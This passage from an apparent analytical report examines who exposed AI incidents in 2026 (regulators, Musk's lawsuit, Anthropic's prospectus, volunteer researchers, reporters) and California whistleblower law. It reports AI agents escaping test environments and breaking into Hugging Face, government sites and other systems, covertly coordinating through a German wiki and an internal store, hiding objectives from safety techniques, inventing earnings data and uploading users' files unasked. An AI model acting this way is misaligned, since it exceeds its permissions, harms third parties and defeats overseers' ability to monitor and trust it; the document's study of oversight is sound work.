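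Other states have joined in, with a weaker grasp of the details. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model behind the attack in July. According to Bonta's complaint, the agents ran on experimental models that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. This difference matters because rules about released products would not have prevented the attack.

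### Whether a news story came first

In 2025 and 2026, regulators sometimes acted after press reports and sometimes without them, so shrinking newsrooms would weaken only some regulation.

| Official action | What came before it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| California's investigation of OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | The victim, which alerted OpenAI |
| The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | A summer of attacks by AI agents | Unclear |
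| The European Commission's questions about the German wiki | A report from OpenAI, on an unknown date | OpenAI or outside researchers |
| Senator Hawley's investigation of Meta's chatbots | Horwitz's story | A reporter |
| The House Oversight Committee's letter about Altman's investments | Stories in *The Wall Street Journal* and from Reuters | Reporters |
| Representative Greg Casar's demand to OpenAI about three fired researchers | A *Wall Street Journal* report on the firings | A reporter |

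California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need a reporter to alert him to the Hugging Face hack. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter item summarising a POLITICO story, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". But he did depend on the victim. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A victim with fewer engineers might never have worked out who had attacked it.

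The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, normally keeps its investigations confidential. The public learned of its inquiry into AI labs from the *New York Post* on 30 September. Earlier coverage may have prompted the inquiry, but the *Post*'s report came after it had begun. The report didn't prompt Bonta's subpoena either. The subpoena became public a day later, but his investigation was already weeks old.

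Members of Congress relied on reporters much more. They have no inspectors inside the labs, and they respond to what voters read. Their requests also carry less force than they seem to. A single representative such as Casar cannot compel an answer. Comer's committee can issue subpoenas, but in May it only asked OpenAI for a briefing and documents. Neither side seems to have published the company's reply.

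Casar called the fired researchers whistleblowers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation, and that the public did not yet know what the information was. A demand based on one news story starts with the same gaps as the story. A committee with subpoena power could fill those gaps if it chose to use that power.

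### What Musk's lawsuit made public

A private lawsuit can force a company to reveal what it has never told a regulator. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued the company and Sam Altman for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. Through discovery, his lawyers obtained emails, messages and private notes, and could question OpenAI's founders under oath. OpenAI's lawyers could use the same process to obtain documents and testimony from Musk.

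In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had sent it in a disappearing email. He also described talks held soon after the firing about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The public could read all this in the transcript months before Farrow and Marantz published their fuller account.

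The most revealing document was the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In late 2017, while the founders argued over whether to create a for-profit company, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. If they changed the structure three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the diary in January 2026 when she ruled that a jury should hear the case. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the entries out of context and had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control.

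None of the four journalistic investigations produced evidence of motive as direct as Brockman's diary, which he wrote at the time for himself, not to persuade anyone. Journalists could have obtained it only if a source had stolen it, and an auditor would have had no reason to ask for it.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026. The documents stayed public, so outsiders benefited from the case even though Musk, who had paid for the lawyers, lost.

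Few people could bring a lawsuit like Musk's. He was extraordinarily rich, believed he had been wronged, and ran a rival lab, which gave him another reason to want OpenAI's documents. Even in a case like his, judges limit discovery to what is relevant to the dispute, and plaintiffs pursue only what might help them win. Musk's case concerned promises about a charity, so his lawyers had little need to ask how OpenAI tested its models.

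Much of what lawyers obtain also stays secret. Parties can mark documents as confidential when they exchange them, and the public normally sees only those filed with the court or shown at trial. The ChatGPT logs in the copyright suits, for example, have gone only to lawyers and experts. A settlement can end disclosure altogether. When Apple settled another of Musk's cases, in which OpenAI was also a defendant, the judge refused to let even OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

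Anyone can download most federal court filings for ten cents a page, but it is often a reporter who finds the important page among thousands. Even Comer's letter cited Reuters on the litigation instead of the court record. If reporters stopped covering the courts, fewer people would know about the evidence in those filings.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A lab that lists on the stock market takes on a large new group of investors whom it must not mislead. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft to the SEC, the markets regulator. The SEC's staff had almost five months to read the drafts before the public version appeared on 26 October. Investors then had 24 days to read it before trading began on 19 November.

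A listed company must publish regular reports on its business and disclose certain events within four business days, including any cyberattack it judges important to investors. The penalties for misleading investors can be far larger than any in SB 53. Investors who relied on a false prospectus when they bought shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. If a false statement cost the buyers a tenth of that, their losses would exceed $8 billion.

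This encourages companies to mention every danger they can think of. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that Anthropic's section on risk ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's section would take almost five hours to read at a normal speed. The length also protects the company, because investors who were warned will find it harder to complain later.

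*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned as a result. It also warned that because the models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work.

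In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that people within the company shared the concern about catastrophe, a statement for which it could be held legally liable. The filing did not describe the staff's disagreement with managers, which Mills reported in Axios a month later, citing sources who described how widespread the doubts were and whom the staff blamed.

Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan's view that these may be the wildest risk disclosures ever is compatible with this, because they are extreme for a company selling shares but mild compared with what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor can't tell from the word "could" whether the chance is 25% or one in a million.

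The prospectus was more precise about power and money. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic's founders can largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that with the employees' support they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Outsiders can learn more from these details about whether anyone could stop a dangerous launch than from many pages of general warnings. Mowshowitz also finds that the company's core plan is to have its models improve their successors.

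### Why investors may hear nothing about harm to others

Under American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion, and the 4,000 bookings its model cancelled cost the hotel group $1 million. Even if Larkfield repaid all of it, that would be 0.001% of the company's value. The incident could be very important to the hotel's guests and still be immaterial to shareholders, unless it threatened the launch or suggested a much bigger problem.

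Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic should publish a second document about how its products could harm people other than investors. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and lists several people whose experiences the prospectus omits, including someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. None of his examples seems to involve Anthropic, so it is not surprising that the prospectus leaves them out.

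Chakravorti's legal point is better. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' profits against a wider public purpose. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He finds that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A company can report on its safety work for years without disclosing how often its safeguards failed.

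Meta has been a listed company since 2012 and has filed thousands of pages with the SEC, but the public learned only from a leak that the company's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

Securities law can still punish a company after someone else exposes the facts. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over how it had described the misuse of users' data. For more than two years it had told investors that such misuse might happen, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data improperly. The public learned about the misuse from reporters. *The Guardian* covered the firm's use of the data in 2015, and a whistleblower's account in two newspapers turned it into a scandal in 2018.

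### Few staff, friendly officials and hostile ones

An agency needs staff to use its compulsory powers. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, and order a lab to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's AI working group, told Benton that the Office needs staff and resources to match the technology. McNamara's co-chair, Brando Benifei, wants the Office to use these powers instead of relying on what companies report about themselves. In California, the title page of the complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta.

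Officials may also become too close to a company they supervise. An official who has approved a company's arrangements has a reason not to look for signs that they are failing. Bonta helped to clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in exchange for a binding agreement that included a committee to review the safety of each model. He still sued a year later, which is good evidence that he hadn't been captured, but also suggests the agreement wasn't working well.

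A government can also be too hostile to a lab. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the government's designation of Anthropic as a national security risk. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "political backlash" over its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Regulators don't depend on a lab's money, but many answer to politicians who have their own quarrels with it. If the FTC demands Anthropic's internal papers, outsiders may therefore struggle to tell a genuine safety inquiry from a reprisal.

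Defenders of regulation reply that a few cases can deter many companies. This is more plausible where penalties are large. A 5% chance of a $2 billion European fine has an expected cost of $100 million, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. The same chance of a $1 million Californian fine has an expected cost of $50,000, less than a leading lab spends on a senior engineer in a month. Managers may worry more about a judge reading their messages, as happened in Musk's case, than about the fine.

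That calculation also depends on the chance of being caught, and somebody has to raise that chance above zero. The factories in Heese's study faced inspectors and fines both before and after their local newspapers closed, but violations rose after the closures. OpenAI told Bonta about its 80 losses of control only after Hugging Face had noticed one of them.

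## Who brought the AI incidents of 2026 to light

Hugging Face had no duty to police OpenAI, so its discovery of the attack supports the hopeful view that victims, academics and watchdog groups can make up for some of the reporters newsrooms lose.

One way to test this view is to ask who first told the public about each incident of 2026. Outsiders were first more often than a sceptic might expect, but mostly with one kind of incident. Even in their best case, they needed reporters to find out what had happened inside the company.

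### The German wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd started looking for other agents that were doing things they shouldn't. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Byrd is a former trader who now researches AI. Stan (2026) points out in *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* that nobody had tipped them off and they weren't auditing OpenAI. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, for kinds of websites that agents might be able to write on, and its suggestions included early wikis.

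In late August they found DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers. People had edited it about 20 times in the previous decade, and then agents edited it more than 15,000 times in a few weeks.

They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history with two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives their fuller count of roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, under more than 3,700 names, and about 1,000 on other sites. The first successful edit came on 24 May, and about 13,000 more followed in the week from 16 June.

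It was harder to show whose agents they were. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can enter any name on a wiki. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The best evidence was that visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the wiki as a person would on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Together these clues made a strong case, but OpenAI's responsibility remained an inference until the company accepted it.

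The researchers gave their report to Reuters before they published it. On 4 September, Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

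OpenAI replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen, since both Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but Willison noticed that this denial covered only the lawyers. OpenAI also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that attack. The complaint about access is partly fair, but OpenAI didn't need to see the researchers' report to say whether it already knew about the wiki.

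The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, as a research question to write up in publications. It had treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach, which has its own procedure. But OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when, as Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

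OpenAI's distinction has some basis, since a few thousand junk pages on a wiki that hardly anyone used did much less harm than a break-in at Hugging Face. But when a research publication describes a type of misbehaviour without naming the website involved, outsiders have nothing to check. Stan argues that OpenAI had been publishing categories of risk while withholding the specific incidents.

Members of Congress had come close to learning about OpenAI's earlier problems a few days before, when OpenAI answered their questions about Hugging Face on 31 August. In a letter dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that a footnote in that answer mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The footnote might not have referred to the wiki, and either way it gave the members very little to follow up.

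### What the researchers and the reporters each proved

Von Arx, Byrd and their colleagues showed what the agents did. Anyone could download the data to check their findings, and Willison turned it into a searchable database within hours. But the group couldn't tell whether the visitors from OpenAI's network were junior engineers or executives.

Seetharaman and Satter reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company knew. Without the researchers, they might have had only a vague story about agents on a foreign website, which OpenAI could easily have dismissed. The reporters also asked two academics to assess the material, and they put its main points to the company before publication. One academic, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, said the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

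The visits from OpenAI's network took place 75 days before the story, while the reporters' sources spoke only of "weeks". Both accounts could be right if a few engineers stopped the agents in June and senior people heard about it later. Only OpenAI's records or the people involved could settle this.

Outside evaluators had missed the wiki even though OpenAI had given them inside access. The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Casar, and the wiki edits had mostly stopped by then. Their report, published on 26 August, left open whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days later, researchers without inside access had answered much of that question.

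Willison couldn't see why OpenAI would cover something up when the evidence was on the public internet. One possible reason is that nobody had traced the evidence to the company in the three months it had been there.

### Who told the public first

The table covers the main incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that became public between July and October 2026. The delay is the time from the start of each incident to the first public account of it.

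| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | Who told the public first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July | 19 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Two weeks at most |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | Outside researchers, with Reuters, 4 September | 103 days |
| Similar activity on other small sites | Mostly May to July | Unknown | Outside researchers, from 4 September | Roughly two to four months |
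| OpenAI agents on Australian government sites | June | Mid-August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 97 days for the main breach |
| OpenAI agents on American government sites | Summer | Unknown | Disputed, about 25 September | Unclear |
| Six further cases at OpenAI | From October 2025 | Unclear | OpenAI, 16 September | Up to 11 months |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to four months |
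| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police | July | By about September | Anthropic, 9 October | Two to three months |

Of the eight incidents in the table, victims were the first to reveal two, outside researchers two and the labs themselves three. Reporters working alone were the first to reveal at most one, the incident involving American government sites. *OpenAI's AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department* (Mark, 2026) credits *The New York Times* with the first report of that incident.

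This suggests that the public would still hear about some AI incidents without investigative reporters. But the tally depends heavily on what counts as one incident. The third row covers at least a dozen websites, so counting each website separately would put outside researchers well ahead.

The count also leaves out what people found out after the first disclosure. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, note that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. Reuters, citing sources, then reported that OpenAI had failed to notice for a week what its agents were doing. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general cited that story and one from Tom's Hardware, whose publisher, Future, is shrinking.

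Officials don't always need newspaper reporting, though. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the researchers' own site, a programmers' forum and posts on X in a letter asking OpenAI for a list of every website its agents had used.

### Australia's email

On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It didn't reach anyone's medical records. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

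According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian* and TechCrunch, somebody read the email the next day, but Services Australia took until 15 September to tell the country's signals intelligence agency and until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman didn't mention it.

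OpenAI apologised, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that it handled its response badly. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a public report, but a poor reason to wait four weeks before telling the owner of a hacked system. Australian officials were not especially quick either, as they had the email for 13 days before the public heard.

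In the American case, it is hard to say who brought the incidents to light first. On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, though it had found no sign that they reached anything private. The same day Transluce, which had been investigating independently, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on an Education Department site and failed. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce had found new details on the open web and taken them to OpenAI. Outsiders had therefore supplied some of the information, even if OpenAI's statement appeared first.

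### When a lab comes first

Anthropic deserves most of the credit for disclosing its own incidents. It began reviewing its models' cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests should have had no internet connection but were set up wrongly. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

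No outsider seems to have been close to finding these break-ins, and the public would probably never have known about them if Anthropic had said nothing. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. In one case the model put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems and was up for about an hour before the registry's security software removed it, but nobody could tell from the removal that an AI lab was behind the package.

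A lab that discloses an incident also gets to interpret it first. In July Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had told the models they were in a simulation. By September it was calling the actions misaligned. Anthropic had altered a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

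Anthropic published the correction itself and released the transcript so that others could check its analysis, which is more than most companies would do. But for about six weeks, outsiders had mainly the company's more favorable interpretation to rely on. Anthropic also withheld the victims' names, so reporters couldn't easily question them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the far larger September review brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside contractor. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported another kind of case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had held direct evidence of the incident since July but had no way of recognising it, and they marked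 the tip as spam, much as the moderator had taken the edits to the German wiki for spam. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

Representative Casar asked both labs how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits, and whether the company had told anyone. In replies that his office published, he says neither lab answered.

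### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI's main response to the wiki affair was a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment, which it published on 16 September together with six new cases. In one, a model invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, models uploaded a user's files to public websites without asking. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice at least one of the cases.

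OpenAI's procedure sets a deadline of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, take longer. The Hugging Face attack, the wiki incident and the Australian breach all affected third parties, so the firmest deadlines would probably not have applied to any of them. OpenAI had known about the Australian breach for about a month when it published the procedure, but it was not among the six cases.

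An OpenAI employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal would help if a middle manager were blocking disclosure, but much less if executives were busy with another scandal and officials had already decided to keep quiet, as Reuters's sources said happened with the wiki.

Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard exists. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that existing US transparency laws wouldn't have covered these events.

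### One alarm, many discoveries

Most of these discoveries trace back to Hugging Face's engineers noticing intruders. That attack prompted Von Arx and Byrd's search, Anthropic's review of its tests and the review in which OpenAI found the Australian breach. If the engineers had missed the intruders, several of the incidents in the table might not have been discovered.

The table can't include incidents that nobody has discovered or disclosed, so it can't show what share of incidents outsiders catch. OpenAI's own figures of more than 80 losses of control and more than 100 organisations warned give a rough sense of what is missing, since outsiders can name perhaps 20 of the places affected. The table also leaves out other labs, although Huamani and Burke report that several of OpenAI's competitors made similar disclosures over the summer.

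The incidents that outsiders found are also an unrepresentative sample. Some left traces on public pages, and others hit victims with good security staff. If an AI deleted a small hotel group's bookings, the company might blame a software update and restore them from a backup.

### The volunteers who went looking

Within hours of the report on the wiki, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents seemed to have posted. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and asked it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to an online group called Swarmchasers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

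This was very fast, and no newsroom could have assigned as many people to it. A newspaper that had paid for the data might also have kept it for its next story. The researchers gave their data away, so strangers could continue their work.

The new finds were mostly weaker than the first. Many consisted of a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the material. The volunteers could read what the agents wrote but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and it accepted responsibility for that only after Reuters had published. Open-web research therefore has trouble establishing who runs the agents unless they are careless or the company admits it.

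The better finds depended heavily on luck. In *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) describes how the researcher Kenneth DeGraff linked agents to a public database of FBI crime figures. Some of his evidence came from a public statistics page on Vanderbilt University's website, which had recorded the agents' visits. Most organisations keep such records private, for good reasons.

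Researchers have leanings too. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast about the dangers of advanced AI, and told Axios that the agents' behaviour was worse than he had expected so soon. Someone with that background may be quicker than most to see a conspiracy in wiki edits. But readers who suspect him of this bias can check the edits themselves, which they can't do with an anonymous source's account.

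### Watchdogs' files and scorecards

Watchdog groups mostly collect what others have uncovered and keep it from being forgotten. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project built "The OpenAI Files" mostly from material that was already public, so a politician or a new reporter can learn in an afternoon what would otherwise take weeks to gather. But they could include the exit agreements only because Piper's sources had given her the papers.

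Scorecards depend on reporters less directly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts gives each lab a letter grade based on published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company can do well by publishing good policies, and the panel can't easily tell whether its managers follow them. The summer 2025 edition noted that OpenAI was the only company it graded to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, and that it had done so only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. So press coverage had given the panel better evidence for grading OpenAI.

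Watchdogs can also be easier to pressure than newspapers. OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston and the Midas Project, among others, in its dispute with Musk. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Johnston wrote that the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. A newspaper would have its lawyers fight such a demand, and many American states give reporters some legal protection for their sources. A tiny nonprofit may have neither the lawyers nor the legal protection, and a former employee who knew that might hesitate to call it.

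### One wiki, three database entries

Incident databases are meant to show how often AI goes wrong and whether the problem is getting worse. They depend on the press more than any other kind of watchdog does. The editors of the volunteer-run AI Incident Database work largely from news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that attaches news articles to each entry and labels its summaries as AI-generated.

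The monitor has at least three entries on the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the takeover to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no year and combines the takeover with the separate attack on Hugging Face. It also classes DseWiki as critical online infrastructure, although the wiki had 20 edits in a decade.

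The software that wrote the summaries may have got the years wrong by guessing, because Seetharaman and Satter wrote "this spring" and "in May", as reporters do, without giving the year. A person would spot the mistake immediately, because in May 2023 ChatGPT was six months old and no lab was running thousands of agents on the web. Someone who fed the summaries into a spreadsheet might miss it, and could report that the same German wiki was hijacked in two different years, both of them wrong.

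People also introduce errors when they retell a story. Nolan wrote in *Fortune* that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. The story Reuters published on 4 September cited people familiar with the matter and made a milder accusation, that there was resistance to a wider investigation.

A database built from news articles may record fewer incidents when newsrooms shrink, even if AI causes just as many. Suppose AI causes 100 incidents every year, and newspapers report 60 one year and 40 the next. The database would show a fall of a third, and a reader might conclude that AI had become safer.

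### Fewer traces to find

Researchers using the open web can establish what agents did in public, often more rigorously than a news story could, and can sometimes identify the lab. They can find out almost nothing about what happened inside it.

Volunteers may also have found an unusually large number of incidents in 2026. OpenAI says it now blocks live internet access in the research environments where these agents ran and gives the agents stored copies of web pages instead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new software that detects a model trying to escape from a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. These changes should protect wikis, hospitals and police departments, but will also leave volunteers with fewer incidents to find.

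Agents that misbehave may then do so mostly on a lab's own machines. This has already happened at least once. In one of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, models passed each other requests and answers through an internal software store. Other agents had done much the same on the German wiki, but no volunteer could have found this case, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

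## Whether insiders can speak without a reporter

Only OpenAI's own staff could have told the public about those messages sooner. Reporters, auditors and regulators depend on people like them. Piper needed former employees' contracts, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff before it judged how fast the company was moving. California has no independent way to check the labs' risk summaries, so its officials are unlikely to spot a false one unless an employee reports it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research group, treats employees' reports as a way of enforcing the rest of the law.

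The loss of reporters would matter less if those employees could safely take their concerns to someone else. In California they mostly can if a lab has broken the law, but many of the dangers that worry safety researchers don't involve breaking the law.

### Whom California protects

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's employment law matters most. The state's whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to every industry. An employee who reasonably believes that her employer has broken the law can tell a government agency, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and the employer may not punish her for it. The statute doesn't cover contractors or warnings about something dangerous but legal.

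SB 53 added some protection for those warnings, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, though a court could limit it to one small team. The danger must also meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) in a single incident. The model must also help to make a weapon of mass destruction, escape control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore wouldn't protect an employee who warned about a cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out.

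The table shows which employees California protects when they tell each kind of recipient.

| Recipient | Report that the lab broke the law | Warning about a legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the employee | Any employee | Safety staff, if the danger is catastrophic |
| The lab's anonymous internal channel | Probably any employee | Safety staff, if the danger is catastrophic |
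| California's attorney general or a federal agency | Any employee | Safety staff, if the danger is catastrophic |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Any employee | Nobody |
| A member of Congress | Unclear outside an official inquiry | Unclear |
| An outside safety group | Nobody, as a rule | Nobody, as a rule |
| A reporter | Nobody, as a rule | Nobody, as a rule |

Amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most employees from SB 53's definition of a whistleblower, according to a San Francisco Public Press investigation that Tarbell helped to fund. The investigation compared the final law with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. On LawAI's closer reading, SB 53 protects safety staff who warn of a catastrophe in advance if they have "reasonable cause" to expect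 one, even if they can't prove it. The Public Press comparison therefore goes too far when it lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and report to the board every quarter. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a lab from trying to identify the person who used the channel, and LawAI expects that labs could often succeed.

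The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is roughly a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer, who earns about $557,000 a year according to self-reported figures in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). A lawsuit could cost a lab far more, because the employee can claim damages. California presumes retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can try to prove that it had another reason.

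### A skipped test at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's published safety framework promises to test whether new models can break into computer systems "where time allows". Before a launch, managers decide there isn't time and skip the test, which breaks no law. An engineer on the testing team thinks the model might attack a hospital group's network without being told to and do perhaps $200 million of damage.

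She could tell her manager, who is best placed to postpone the launch. But California law wouldn't protect her, because Larkfield has broken no law and the danger is too small to count as catastrophic. The anonymous channel has the same limits. And if only four people know about the skipped test, Larkfield could quickly guess who wrote in.

The attorney general's office might listen, but the law wouldn't protect her there either. LawAI points out that the office also has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. A member of Congress could ask Larkfield an awkward question, but it isn't clear whether SB 53, which protects some reports to a "federal authority", covers reports to Congress.

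If METR had staff at Larkfield, the employee might mention the test to them over lunch. Larkfield could treat that conversation as part of her job, or decide afterwards that it wasn't. A reporter could warn the hospitals before the launch, but Larkfield could fire her for calling a reporter and possibly sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

If she reasonably expected $2 billion of damage instead, SB 53 would protect her when she told her manager, the attorney general or a federal agency. Her protection also depends on how Larkfield's lawyers worded its framework. If the framework had promised to test "every new model", skipping the test would break SB 53, and any employee could report it to the state, however small the danger.

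### Help from Europe and from shareholder law

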